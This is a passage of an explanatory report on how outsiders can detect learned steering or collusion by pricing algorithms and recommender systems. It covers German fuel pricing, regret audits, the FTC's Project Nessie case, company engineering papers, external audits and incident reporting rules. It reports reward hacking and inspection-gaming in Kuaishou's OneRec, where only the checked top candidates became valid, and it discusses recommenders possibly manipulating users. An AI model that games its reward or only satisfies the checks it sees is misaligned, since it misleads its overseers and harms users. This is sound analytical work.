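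But people could have designed a program to follow price cuts. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the period the study covers. According to Harrington (2024), stations there widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If neighboring stations used the same product, its design could explain much of their behavior. Clark and Ershov say they could not observe which software each station used, and they recommend that the authorities take a census of the software in use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the software companies or gasoline brands they mention.

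The German stations became more responsive only to price cuts, while the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested in simulations reacted to increases almost as they did to cuts. The stations' behavior looks more like deliberate price matching than the accidental pattern in the simulations, although it doesn't show whether a person or a training process was responsible. A price-matching rule could raise prices without any learning. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay point out that software lets companies commit to reacting to their competitors' prices, which may change how they compete.

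The one-year delay could help separate these explanations, because a fixed rule should take effect as soon as a station installs it. But software companies also update their products, and managers may need time to trust a program before they let it set prices alone. Investigators can't distinguish these possibilities from the price records alone. They would also need the software's version history and its settings at each station.

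### An audit that doesn't need the cause

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that avoids part of the attribution problem. Under the prevailing reading of US antitrust law, sellers who reach high prices without communicating are generally not liable. The researchers suggest requiring any seller that uses a pricing algorithm to log enough data to show that its prices are plausibly competitive.

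The audit measures *regret*, the extra profit the seller could have made by pricing differently. For each price the seller charged, an auditor takes the rounds in which it charged that price and looks for the best replacement. If $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ is what the seller would have sold at price $p$ given its rivals' actual prices, $c$ is its cost per unit, and there are $T$ rounds, the average regret is

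$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\Big[(p'-c)\,x_t(p')-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

In the example with two gas stations, a station that charges 6 every day while its rival does the same earns 36 a day, but it could have earned 40.5 by charging 4.5. Its regret is the difference, 4.5 a day, so it fails the audit. Two stations charging 4 have no regret and pass. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed in each round, so it leaves out any later retaliation. A station that stays at 6 fails whether its past cuts led to price wars or its program never tried a cut.

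Nobody observes what a station would have sold at a price it didn't charge, so the seller has to vary its prices at random and log the probability of each one. If it charges 4.5 on a randomly chosen 2 percent of days, the auditor can weight each of those days by 50 to estimate what charging 4.5 every day would have earned. The estimate is noisy, so the audit needs a lot of data, and the seller loses a little money on the experiments.

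The original test required every permitted price to have some chance of appearing in every round, which would exclude a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement. Where the data don't show what would have happened at other prices, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if even that is low.

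Because the regulator may not know a seller's costs, the audit deliberately passes any seller whose prices would make sense for *some* cost in a plausible range. If the station charging 6 could claim a cost of 3 per unit, 6 would be its best price against a rival charging 6, and its regret would be zero. In simulations, Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learners that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but showed low regret when the permitted range extended far above the true cost. They suggest that regulators also investigate which costs are reasonable. That should be easier for gasoline, which has a wholesale price, than for most goods sold online.

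Hartline and colleagues prefer this audit to testing a program on simulated inputs, partly because of the Volkswagen case. The audit uses data from normal operation, but the seller keeps the logs, so the regulator would need to check that they are complete. The German price reports would not be enough, because the audit also requires the amount sold, the seller's costs and the random experiments.

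### Project Nessie

Public prices don't always expose a pricing strategy, even one that people designed. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states filed an antitrust suit against Amazon, partly over a tool known internally as Project Nessie. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports the FTC's allegation that the tool identified products where it predicted other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases. The FTC says Amazon used the tool to take more than a billion dollars from American shoppers. Amazon replies that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. The company says the tool was meant to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it stopped using the tool several years ago.

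The two-station example shows why such a prediction would be valuable. Suppose both stations charge 4 and one considers raising its price to 6. If the rival follows, the first station earns 36 instead of 32, but if the rival stays at 4, it earns only 24. Raising the price therefore pays if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow. A program that could predict which rivals matched prices automatically could pick out the products where a rival was likely enough to follow.

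The alleged strategy would be a form of steering. But as the FTC describes it, people at Amazon built a tool for this purpose, so the case isn't evidence that an algorithm found the strategy by itself. A reinforcement learner trained on profit could plausibly find something similar if it tried enough price increases and kept them in place long enough to record which competitors matched them.

A shopper or economist watching prices would have seen Amazon's price go up and another store's price follow, which also happens when a manufacturer raises its wholesale price. They would have needed Amazon's forecasts or internal documents to identify a strategy. A company can also easily switch off a tool it designed, and if it did so when outsiders were likely to be watching, they would see ordinary prices.

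The court has not yet ruled on whether the FTC's account is true. A federal judge let the suit's core claims proceed in 2024 and set a trial without a jury for early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You*. In October 2026 the judge refused to delay the trial (Koenig 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). A week later Amazon asked the judge to remove the Nessie claims, according to Riley (2026) in *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*. At a pretrial hearing in early December, the two sides' economists still disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*).

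### Why feeds and ad auctions have no such record

Compulsory reporting in Germany began about four years before pricing software became widespread, so the researchers had records of how stations behaved without it. Most outsiders who study a recommender have no such baseline. The researchers also didn't need a company's permission to look, and they could publish whatever they found. They had a natural benchmark too, because a station's margin is its price minus a wholesale price it doesn't control. The reporting requirement therefore helped with every step from recording to publication, though only partly with attribution.

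A similar requirement would be harder to design for a recommender. A gas station charges every driver the same posted price at any moment, so one number describes its conduct. A recommender shows each person a different list, and a complete public record would expose what everyone watches. That record would also be hard to interpret without a randomly assigned comparison group, because there is no benchmark for a person's taste in videos comparable to the wholesale price of gasoline. Regulators have tried to give researchers some access to platform data, but no recommender has anything like a public feed of every decision.

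An advertiser normally sees only the results of its own campaigns, while the platform that runs the ad auction keeps the full record of bids. In another lawsuit, the FTC and 22 state attorneys general accuse Amazon of secretly manipulating its ad auctions for six years and taking more than \$20 billion from about 1.2 million advertisers, as Mon (2026) explains in *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement*. That would average nearly \$17,000 per advertiser. If the allegation is true, many businesses with a direct financial interest in their results overpaid for years, and none of them could compare their prices with what the same bids would have cost under the rules they expected.

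A platform could publish auction records without revealing who saw each ad, for instance by reporting the bids, the winner's payment and the broad category of each slot after a delay. But public bids would also help bidders monitor each other, which can make high prices easier to sustain. The German rule has the same drawback, because the live prices that let economists study the stations also gave pricing programs training data and nearly perfect information about rivals' prices.

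## What outsiders can learn from company papers and audits

Outsiders can study a video or social media company's systems by reading what its engineers publish and by auditing the product, which means testing it from outside the team that runs it. They can't look up the company's decisions the way economists looked up German gasoline prices. Engineering papers often state a system's reward and horizon, which is enough to judge whether it has an incentive to steer users, but they rarely explain how the system achieved its gains.

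### Systems that look ahead

YouTube's best-documented reinforcement learner is one of several programs that nominate videos from a catalog of millions. A separate model ranks those videos and builds the page. In 2019, YouTube's engineers reported that training credited each nomination with rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. Training could therefore favor a video that started a long evening of viewing, but not one that changed a viewer's taste in a way that only increased viewing a month later.

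The 0.85 percent gain in watch time mentioned earlier came from adapting the training to the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. If the program draws $K$ videos independently, and each draw picks a particular video with probability $\pi$, that video appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training that tries to raise this probability, rather than $\pi$ itself, multiplies each adjustment by

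$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

YouTube set $K$ to 16, which makes the multiplier about 14 for a video with a 1 percent chance per draw and less than 0.1 for one with a 30 percent chance. Training therefore stops promoting videos that will almost certainly appear anyway and concentrates on less likely ones.

This would improve a selection of videos even if nobody's tastes ever changed. The engineers published no comparison with a version that ignored later rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether looking ahead contributed anything. They also reported no safety, quality or diversity checks, although YouTube may have had some.

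Also in 2019, Facebook described a learning system that decides whether to send someone a notification. Its reward counted the person's activity and interactions, minus a penalty for sending. Facebook's engineers had a tool that checked logged data to see whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. Among other things, the tool looked for features of a person's situation that the system's actions affected and that predicted reward. If there were none, the system could treat each decision separately.

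A problem passes that check only if the program can influence something that affects reward. This is close to the causal path that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define learnable tampering, but Facebook's engineers treated it as a reason to use reinforcement learning rather than as a warning. The influence may be harmless, as when someone answers a friend's message today and has more replies to read tomorrow, but the tool doesn't distinguish this from a growing habit of checking the phone.

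The notification learner raised activity and interactions. A separate control kept its sending rate close to the old system's, which ruled out the simplest strategy of sending more notifications. Facebook also logged the probability of each decision, which would make a later investigation much easier, but outsiders have only the description, not the logs.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner with a much longer horizon. It runs on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and training rewards it for shortening the time until a person next opens the app. Each later return counts 5 percent less than the one before. For someone who opens the app once a day, a return two weeks from now still counts about half as much as tomorrow's.

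This learner selects videos indirectly, by setting eight weights between 0 and 4 that combine other models' predictions into a ranking. Those models predict eight kinds of response to each video, such as a like, a comment or a long view. The learner sets new weights for every request, based partly on the person's age, gender, location and recent behavior.

In a live test against an older method of tuning the weights, the gain in app openings grew steadily for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100, and then leveled off at 0.45 percent. Daily users rose by 0.2 percent. The engineers did not explain the late jump. Better training, an outside event or a change in the users could have caused it. The averages show no early loss of the kind that deliberate steering might cause, but an average can hide one, as explained earlier.

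Unlike YouTube's engineers, Cai and colleagues published a test of whether looking ahead mattered, using a simulator built from a public set of Kuaishou's logs. Simulated users came back after 2.001 days on average when a simplified version of the learner counted only the next return, and after 1.961 days when it counted later returns too. Counting later returns helped a little, but the comparison doesn't show what the learner did differently.

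Kuaishou could answer much of that question with one chart, since there are only eight weights to plot. Averaging them by type of user and by weeks of exposure would show, for example, whether the learner had begun to give more weight to comments for people who seldom visit.

### Where Pinterest's gains came from

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest added one prediction to an existing recommender: the chance that a person will save an item and look at it again within a week. Over two months, with about 12 million people in each group, the change raised the number of active users by 0.1 percent and total time on the site by 0.39 percent.

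Saves rose most for topics that people tend to revisit, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for finance, health and quotations. This comparison is good evidence that the system worked as designed, since an engineer could have predicted the shift from the formula, but it doesn't show whether anyone's interests changed. The drop in saves for some topics is a side effect that the average would have hidden, and it matters because a health tip can be useful to someone who never opens it again.

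People who revisit saved items soon are more active over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this may be only because active people come back sooner.

The same problem affects the downstream rewards that Pinterest has deployed on its home feed, search results and notifications. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest chose them. Its engineers studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of two weeks, and looked for behavior that preceded a jump to at least three days a week for the next two weeks. About 4 percent of these people made that jump. Clicks looked like a good sign under one method of analysis, but a bad sign once the engineers adjusted for how much each person had seen. Saves looked like a good sign under both methods, as did a long chain of related items, which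 Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole".

The engineers acknowledge that part of this evidence is observational. If long chains are only a sign that people were already becoming enthusiastic, rewarding the chains could train the system to produce them without making anyone more likely to return. Pinterest guarded against this by measuring retention in live tests, but those tests could not show whether people returned because they found the site more useful or harder to stop using.

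### Kuaishou's disclosed case of reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system is optimized for a flawed reward until it exploits the flaws. Kuaishou's engineers have reported it in their own product. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that generates a short code for each video it recommends, much as a language model generates words. The engineers first train it on videos that people have been shown. They then have it generate recommendations for a sample of users and score these with a second model that predicts how the users would respond. Finally, they train the recommender to produce higher-scoring recommendations.

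In one experiment, the engineers scored recommendations by the predicted chance that a person would view the video. The score was 5.6 percent higher when the system learned from its own recommendations than when it learned from those of a fixed earlier model, but time spent in the app barely moved, from 1.51 to 1.56 percent above the level with Kuaishou's traditional recommender. The engineers blamed a poorly defined reward that had led to "slight reward hacking".

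This is a disclosed case of metric gaming, the mildest grade of strategic misbehavior, and the evidence for it is modest. The report gives no examples of recommendations that fooled the scoring model. Total watch time rose from 5.35 to 6.19 percent above the traditional system, so some of the higher score reflected real viewing. The engineers could notice the problem because their reward was a prediction of something they also measured. If a recommender had increased viewing by an unwelcome method, there would have been no gap between the predicted and measured values.

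A second fault in the same system looks more like passing an inspection. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated matched no video at all. The engineers added a reward for valid codes but at first applied it only to the five most likely of every 128 candidates. Soon those five were always valid, while the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. When the engineers checked five random candidates instead, the overall share climbed to 95 percent. The system didn't need any notion of being inspected to produce the first result, since training had improved only the outputs that the engineers checked. But anyone who looked only at the five most likely codes would have thought the fault was fixed.

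The third problem involved content farms, accounts that repost and clip other people's videos. Without a filter, OneRec showed significantly more of their material than the old system had, though it did better on several business metrics. The engineers reduced the reward for such videos once their share passed a chosen limit, which cut their exposure by 9.59 percent without hurting watch time. They could do this because Kuaishou could already identify content-farm videos, whereas no such label exists for videos that make a particular person more predictable.

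The successor system, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), replaced the scoring model's predictions with people's actual viewing. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long that person watched others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter earn a positive reward, and those marked with a "dislike" earn a negative one. The paper says that this avoids reward hacking. It prevents the system from exploiting a scoring model's mistakes, but the system can still learn to recommend whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they are glad they watched it.

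A side-by-side test also compared the two kinds of reward. On the main app, time spent rose by 0.27 percent with the scoring model and 0.30 percent with actual viewing. But comments rose by 15.5 percent with the scoring model and only 0.9 percent with actual viewing. Two systems that look equivalent on the company's most important metric can therefore have quite different effects on users.

The most worrying numbers are in an appendix. In the main one-week test, the new system handled only some of the requests. In a smaller group where it handled all of them, views of new videos with little or no audience fell by 44.7 percent on the main app and 36.7 percent on a lighter version, compared with the first OneRec. Time in the app still rose by 0.4 and 1.0 percent, respectively. The engineers call the drop in views a critical challenge and deserve credit for publishing it, but they don't establish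 whether the cause is the reward, the lack of data about new videos or something else the system learned.

### Finding out what went wrong

Other teams have looked more closely at how optimizing a score can go wrong. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring model that the retailer JD.com uses as a reward. In lists of 50 candidates, the recommender alone ranked the item each customer went on to choose at 15.8 on average, and the scoring model ranked it at 15.3. With 128 candidates, the scoring model did slightly worse than the recommender.

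That average includes cases that were hard for the recommender, where the scoring model moved the right item up by about 11 places in the list of 50. In the other cases, it helped little or did harm. The scoring model had been trained on records of items the company had already shown, so it could score a popular item above a less familiar one that the customer wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore let the score influence training only where it seemed reliable. In a live test, views of product pages rose by 0.43 percent.

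*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) comes closer to a full diagnosis, though it uses offline product data rather than a live service. Researchers trained a recommender to get high scores from a scoring model, and it began recommending the same few items to too many people. When the scoring model ranked a catalog of beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different items first for different users, so the recommender wasn't simply copying its rankings. The researchers then repeated the training with random rewards and with a simple rule, and neither caused the recommender to favor the same few items.

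These controls rule out reinforcement learning in general as the explanation and point to the interaction with that particular reward. Kuaishou could run similar controls to find out why OneRec favors established videos, and training the few extra models needed would be much cheaper than a year-long holdout.

None of these cases involves steering. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that OneRec learns to agree with its scoring model rather than to maximize long-term reward. The reward for OneRec's successor also comes from how users watch individual videos. Kuaishou's engineers acknowledge that they still use a rule to link short-term viewing to long-term value, and they want future versions to optimize long-term value directly. If they succeed, the incentive to change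 users will grow and comparisons like those above will matter more.

### What the published results leave out

The table compares what engineers reported about six systems. An empty safeguard means only that they didn't report one.

| System | Reward and horizon | What it controls | Main result | Reported safeguards | Evidence about how the gain arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube nominations, 2019 | Watch time, 4 to 10 hours | Which videos reach the final ranking | 0.85% more watch time | – | Tests of the training corrections, none of looking ahead |
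| Facebook notifications, 2019 | Later activity and interactions, minus a cost for sending | Send or drop | More activity and interactions | Sending rate close to the old system's | Gain grew as the learner trained on its own data |
| Kuaishou retention, 2023 | Time until return, over many visits | Eight ranking weights | 0.45% more app openings | – | Simulated test of looking ahead |
| Pinterest revisits, 2025 | Save and return within a week | One term in the ranking score | 0.1% more active users | – | Breakdown by topic |
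| OneRec, 2025 | Predicted response to each video | Which videos to recommend | 0.54% and 1.24% more time in two apps | Validity reward, lower reward for content farms | Comparisons of rewards and training methods |
| OneRec-V2, 2025 | Actual viewing of each video, and dislikes | Which videos to recommend | 0.47% and 0.74% more time in two apps | Negative reward for dislikes | Comparison of rewards, and a test on all requests |

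A paper can describe a broader system than the one the company deployed. In 2021, engineers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, described a learner for new products whose actions included a ranking score and something like a price. Only the ranking score had any effect in the live system. An outsider who read the formal description could wrongly conclude that the learner controlled prices.

Newer papers report more side effects, but mostly commercial ones. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day test on the Chinese wholesale site 1688 that raised sales by 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 6.1 percent. The engineers also found that less popular products got more exposure. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026), the operators of a Japanese job-matching service tested recommendations designed to keep job seekers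 on the site and also tracked whether employers left. These checks protect sellers and employers, whose departure would cost the company money. They don't measure whether the recommender changed what shoppers or job seekers want.

Short tests are another weakness. Both OneRec reports base their main results on one week of testing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects evidence from several companies that effects can keep changing for months. For example, when the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

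Some companies are also automating the choice of what to test. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a program that proposes recommendation strategies for a short-video shopping service and adjusts them based on the results of live A/B tests. The program raised sales by 4.8 percent, and every guardrail metric improved. This is the outer loop described in earlier sections, with fewer people involved. An engineer who invents a new ranking rule usually knows why it should work and might reject a manipulative one. The program selects strategies by their measured results, so it could keep one because of a harmful effect that no guardrail metric captures.

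Published papers are also a selected sample, because engineers usually write about systems that worked and may never publish an embarrassing failure. The OneRec reports show that some engineers will describe reward hacking when they can present it as a technical problem with a solution. A lack of reports is therefore slightly stronger evidence against crude gaming of that kind. It is still weak evidence against steering, because admitting that a product had learned to change its users would be far more damaging than admitting that it had generated invalid codes.

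### Testing a recommender from outside

Auditors who don't want to rely on a company's own description of its system can create *scripted accounts*, which follow fixed instructions. One account might watch every knitting video it sees while another picks videos at random. Because the auditor controls each account's history, any consistent difference in what the platform shows them must come from that history or from how the platform treats the accounts.

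A more careful audit uses pairs of accounts that replay a real person's viewing history up to some date. One account then continues with the videos the person chose, while the other follows recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. If the second account ends up with more extreme videos, the recommender is offering more extreme material than the person would have chosen. The person was seeking out the extreme material if the second account ends up with milder videos. But earlier recommendations may have shaped the history that both accounts replay.

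A scripted account has no tastes to change, so it can't show whether recommendations change people. The recommender might still use a strategy on it that was learned from people. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed, a scripted left-wing account would have received a run of right-wing items early on, followed by left-wing ones. An auditor could record that sequence, but would need the platform's own click predictions to know whether the recommender had given up clicks to show it. Without those predictions, the auditor couldn't rule out ordinary exploration.

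Scripts can also miss the users a strategy affects. If it affects 2 percent of users and an auditor copies the histories of 100 users chosen at random, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the 100 is affected. If the recommender identifies its targets by behavior that a script doesn't reproduce, such as hesitating before closing the app at night, adding more accounts won't help. A platform may also recognize automated accounts and treat them differently.

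Real people can supply more realistic data by installing a browser extension that records what a site shows them and what they click. Such *data donation* can follow the same people for months. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the extension can't record what happens in a phone app or which items the recommender considered and rejected. If volunteers' tastes narrow over a year, the auditor can document the narrowing but will struggle to separate the recommender's influence from the volunteers' own choices.

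Creators are even less able to work out how a platform treats their posts. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes a 2016 study in which researchers tried to predict how often people would share a tweet. Their best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than one that ignored the tweet's content. In Narayanan's simulation, making a post 10 percent less likely to be seen barely changed its reach, while a 20 percent reduction cut its reach to about a tenth. A creator whose post fails therefore can't tell whether the platform demoted it or it was just unlucky.

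Randomized experiments, such as the two on Twitter and X described earlier, are the best way to measure how a recommender affects people. But a platform can change its ranking while an experiment is running. Suppose 10 percent of posts in the ranked feed normally come from unreliable sources, compared with 4 percent in the chronological feed. If the company takes emergency measures during an election that cut the ranked feed's share to 5 percent, researchers will measure a gap of one percentage point instead of six. Their result will be accurate for those weeks but will understate the usual gap. Readers would need a dated list of the ranking changes to interpret it.

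Researchers with platform data can also be limited by what the logs record. In the sleep-reminder experiment, Luo, Yao and Zhang studied changes in each person's first 20 recommendations of the day. People often open the app several times a day, so a morning reminder could already have altered that evening's recommendations. The daily record therefore mixed recommendations from before and after the reminder. Studying a strategy carried out within a single session would require a record of each recommendation in order.

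| Method | What it can establish | What it can show about a learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How recommendations respond to a chosen history | A suspicious sequence, without the reason for it |
| Donated data | What volunteers saw and did | Little without a comparison group |
| Randomized experiment on users | What a feed changes in people | The effects, without showing whether training rewarded them |

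### Access to code and data

Outsiders can sometimes explain what they see on a platform just by knowing its objective. Narayanan writes that YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate before 2012, which led to widespread clickbait thumbnails. He also suggests that TikTok's emphasis on whether people finish a video may explain why very short videos remain so common there. Both patterns would follow from a simple objective and creators' attempts to satisfy it, so outsiders can understand them without inspecting a trained model.

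Ranking code is most useful to outsiders when engineers set the weights by hand, as in Facebook's 2018 formula. Twitter's released code omits the weights of its trained models, an omission that matters more when a system relies mostly on a single network. In a system like OneRec, the code that generates recommendations would reveal almost nothing about which videos the system is likely to recommend, because that depends on the trained network. Outsiders would learn more about the system's incentives from a description of the reward, the horizon and the metrics that engineers use to choose between versions.

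In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and elections. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its recommender. A platform can ask to change a researcher's request that would expose trade secrets, which could easily include the details of a reward. Researchers can't use the law to make a platform retrain a model or run a new experiment.

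If the platform logs the probability of each recommendation, as Facebook did for notifications, researchers can estimate how people would have responded to a different policy. They do this by reweighting the records, much as in the pricing audit described earlier. For example, if the platform recommended a video with probability 0.2 and a more cautious policy would have recommended it with probability 0.3, that record counts 1.5 times.

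The method breaks down for the long sequences that steering would involve, because the weights multiply. After 20 recommendations that each have a weight of 1.5, one person's history counts

$$1.5^{20}\approx 3{,}300$$

times, and a few unusual people can determine the whole result. Matveev and colleagues faced this problem when training their recommender and limited the number of weights they multiplied, which reduces the noise but no longer corrects fully for the difference between the policies. Researchers who want to study steering would therefore often learn more from the results of a long holdout that the company has already run than from a complete log of its recommendations.

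## Reporting duties, leaks and court records

If a company ran a long holdout and found that its recommender had been steering people, it would usually have no duty to tell anyone. The finding would have to reach the public through a journalist, a regulator, an employee or a court. The main public collections of reports of harm caused by AI depend mostly on journalists.

### What gets into an incident database

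The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near misses involving AI. Anyone can submit a published report, such as a news article or a court filing, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts this with American aviation, where the law requires companies to report.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions: whether a specific event occurred, whether the source establishes that an AI system was involved, whether the system helped cause the event, whether the event harmed or nearly harmed someone, and whether the evidence is adequate.

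The recommender that narrowed its viewers' tastes to cooking videos would fail at the first question. Nothing happened to anyone on a particular day, and the viewers don't know that their tastes have narrowed. The company's dashboard shows a small rise in watch time. Even if the figures leaked, no journalist would write about them, because they contain no event or identifiable victim.

Even published proof of steering might not count as an incident. The proof would compare groups of users, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an "issue" if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. This separate category covers hazards, as well as harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The study of German gas stations would probably count as an issue too.

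If the company itself discovered the strategy and withdrew it, the database might not record the episode. The guide normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, and it doesn't usually count a near miss if the system's own safeguards worked as designed. A live A/B test is a borderline case, because real people use the new version while the company is testing it.

These rules suit an archive that needs entries people can check. They also allow entries about recommenders, since Atherton and McGregor list harmful rankings and recommendations among the ways an AI system can cause an incident. The database's first entry is about YouTube's app for children showing them unsuitable videos. Parents could see those videos, but no one can see a gradual change in taste in the same way. The database's founders noticed this limitation early. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*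 (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls their definition of an incident "eventy" and describes a backlog of submissions that did not fit it.

An incident database entry also contains little information about what a system learned. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula could qualify as an incident under that test even if its model did nothing except predict reshares accurately. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats some uncertainty about cause and harm as unavoidable in such records.

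The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related groups a day into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated news. The overview gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30.

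The OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of cases, and it plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions. It attaches articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. That works for a car crash, but a company's conduct that emerges over several years through a leak, a lawsuit and an unsealed file could appear as three incidents. The conduct could also be missing if the articles describe an "auction program" and the news service doesn't tag them as being about AI.

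Trends in the data are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If 20 of 100 stories concern ad systems one year and 20 of 200 do the next, because coverage of deepfakes has surged, the share for ad systems halves even though the number of stories about them stays the same.

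A count of entries about recommenders, bidders or cooling controllers would therefore mainly measure what reporters noticed and could describe as an event.

### Crashes that companies must report

American rules for automated driving show how much difference a legal duty to report can make. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person stays attentive.

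NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes when companies must currently report crashes. A company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged within the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or sent to the hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, a crash that requires a vehicle to be towed also counts. Companies must also report these systems' less serious crashes monthly if there was property damage and the damage probably exceeds \$1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

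The company's duty to report begins when it receives an allegation of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. It doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault or confirm that the crash happened as described. The order therefore skips recognition and attribution, two of the hardest steps between a learned behavior and a public report. In the invented example near the start of this report, skipping those steps and making publication certain would raise the detection probability from 0.024 to 0.4.

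According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency releases crash reports every month as a downloadable table with the company, vehicle model, month and circumstances. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Those are some of the details an outsider would most need to work out the cause.

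A lack of reports can still mislead. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and if a car doesn't transmit crash data, its maker may learn of a crash only when the owner reports it. Suppose two manufacturers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. One manufacturer learns of 95 from its cars' transmissions, and the other learns of 30 from customers. The first manufacturer's system will look about three times as dangerous because its records are better. NHTSA warns against treating its data as representative, and it doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

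The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It estimates that the current order takes the companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, or about nine full-time jobs. That seems like little work for a record that has prompted many investigations.

Recommenders have no reporting trigger comparable to an inflated air bag. A regulator could create one, for example by requiring a report when late-night use rises by a certain amount compared with a holdout group. But the company would need a holdout group, and a recommender that changed people's tastes without increasing their late-night use would not set off the trigger.

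### Aviation's protected reports

Pilots and mechanics often notice hazards that cause no accident. In the United States, they can report these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA runs. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants and others can also report incidents they were involved in or saw. The FAA describes the system as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

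People who file a report may avoid punishment for their own mistakes. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if they meet the conditions listed in NASA (2021). These include sending the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and not having been found in violation in an FAA enforcement action during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations.

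NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. According to a NASA presentation, it received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. At least two analysts read each report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the analysts' combined experience at more than 175,000 flight hours, so they can recognize a hazard that the reporter only partly understood. Urgent cases can lead to an alert. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, put the share of reports that the public sees at about 7 percent in 2018.

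A similar system for machine learning could collect reports from engineers who notice an odd gain in an A/B test but can't explain it. Few of them would go to a newspaper with something so inconclusive. If engineers at four companies separately reported that a retention reward had increased late-night viewing, an analyst might notice a pattern that no single engineer could see.

Two features of aviation reporting would be hard to copy. With the names removed, a report about a stuck landing gear could come from many airlines, but a report about a video recommender with two billion users could come from very few companies. Pilots also have a personal reason to file, because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licenses. Engineers rarely face a penalty for what a recommender learned and may risk their jobs by reporting it, so they would need protection from their employers more than immunity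 from the regulator.

### Which AI laws would apply

Lawmakers have begun to require incident reports for AI, though mostly for other kinds of systems. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

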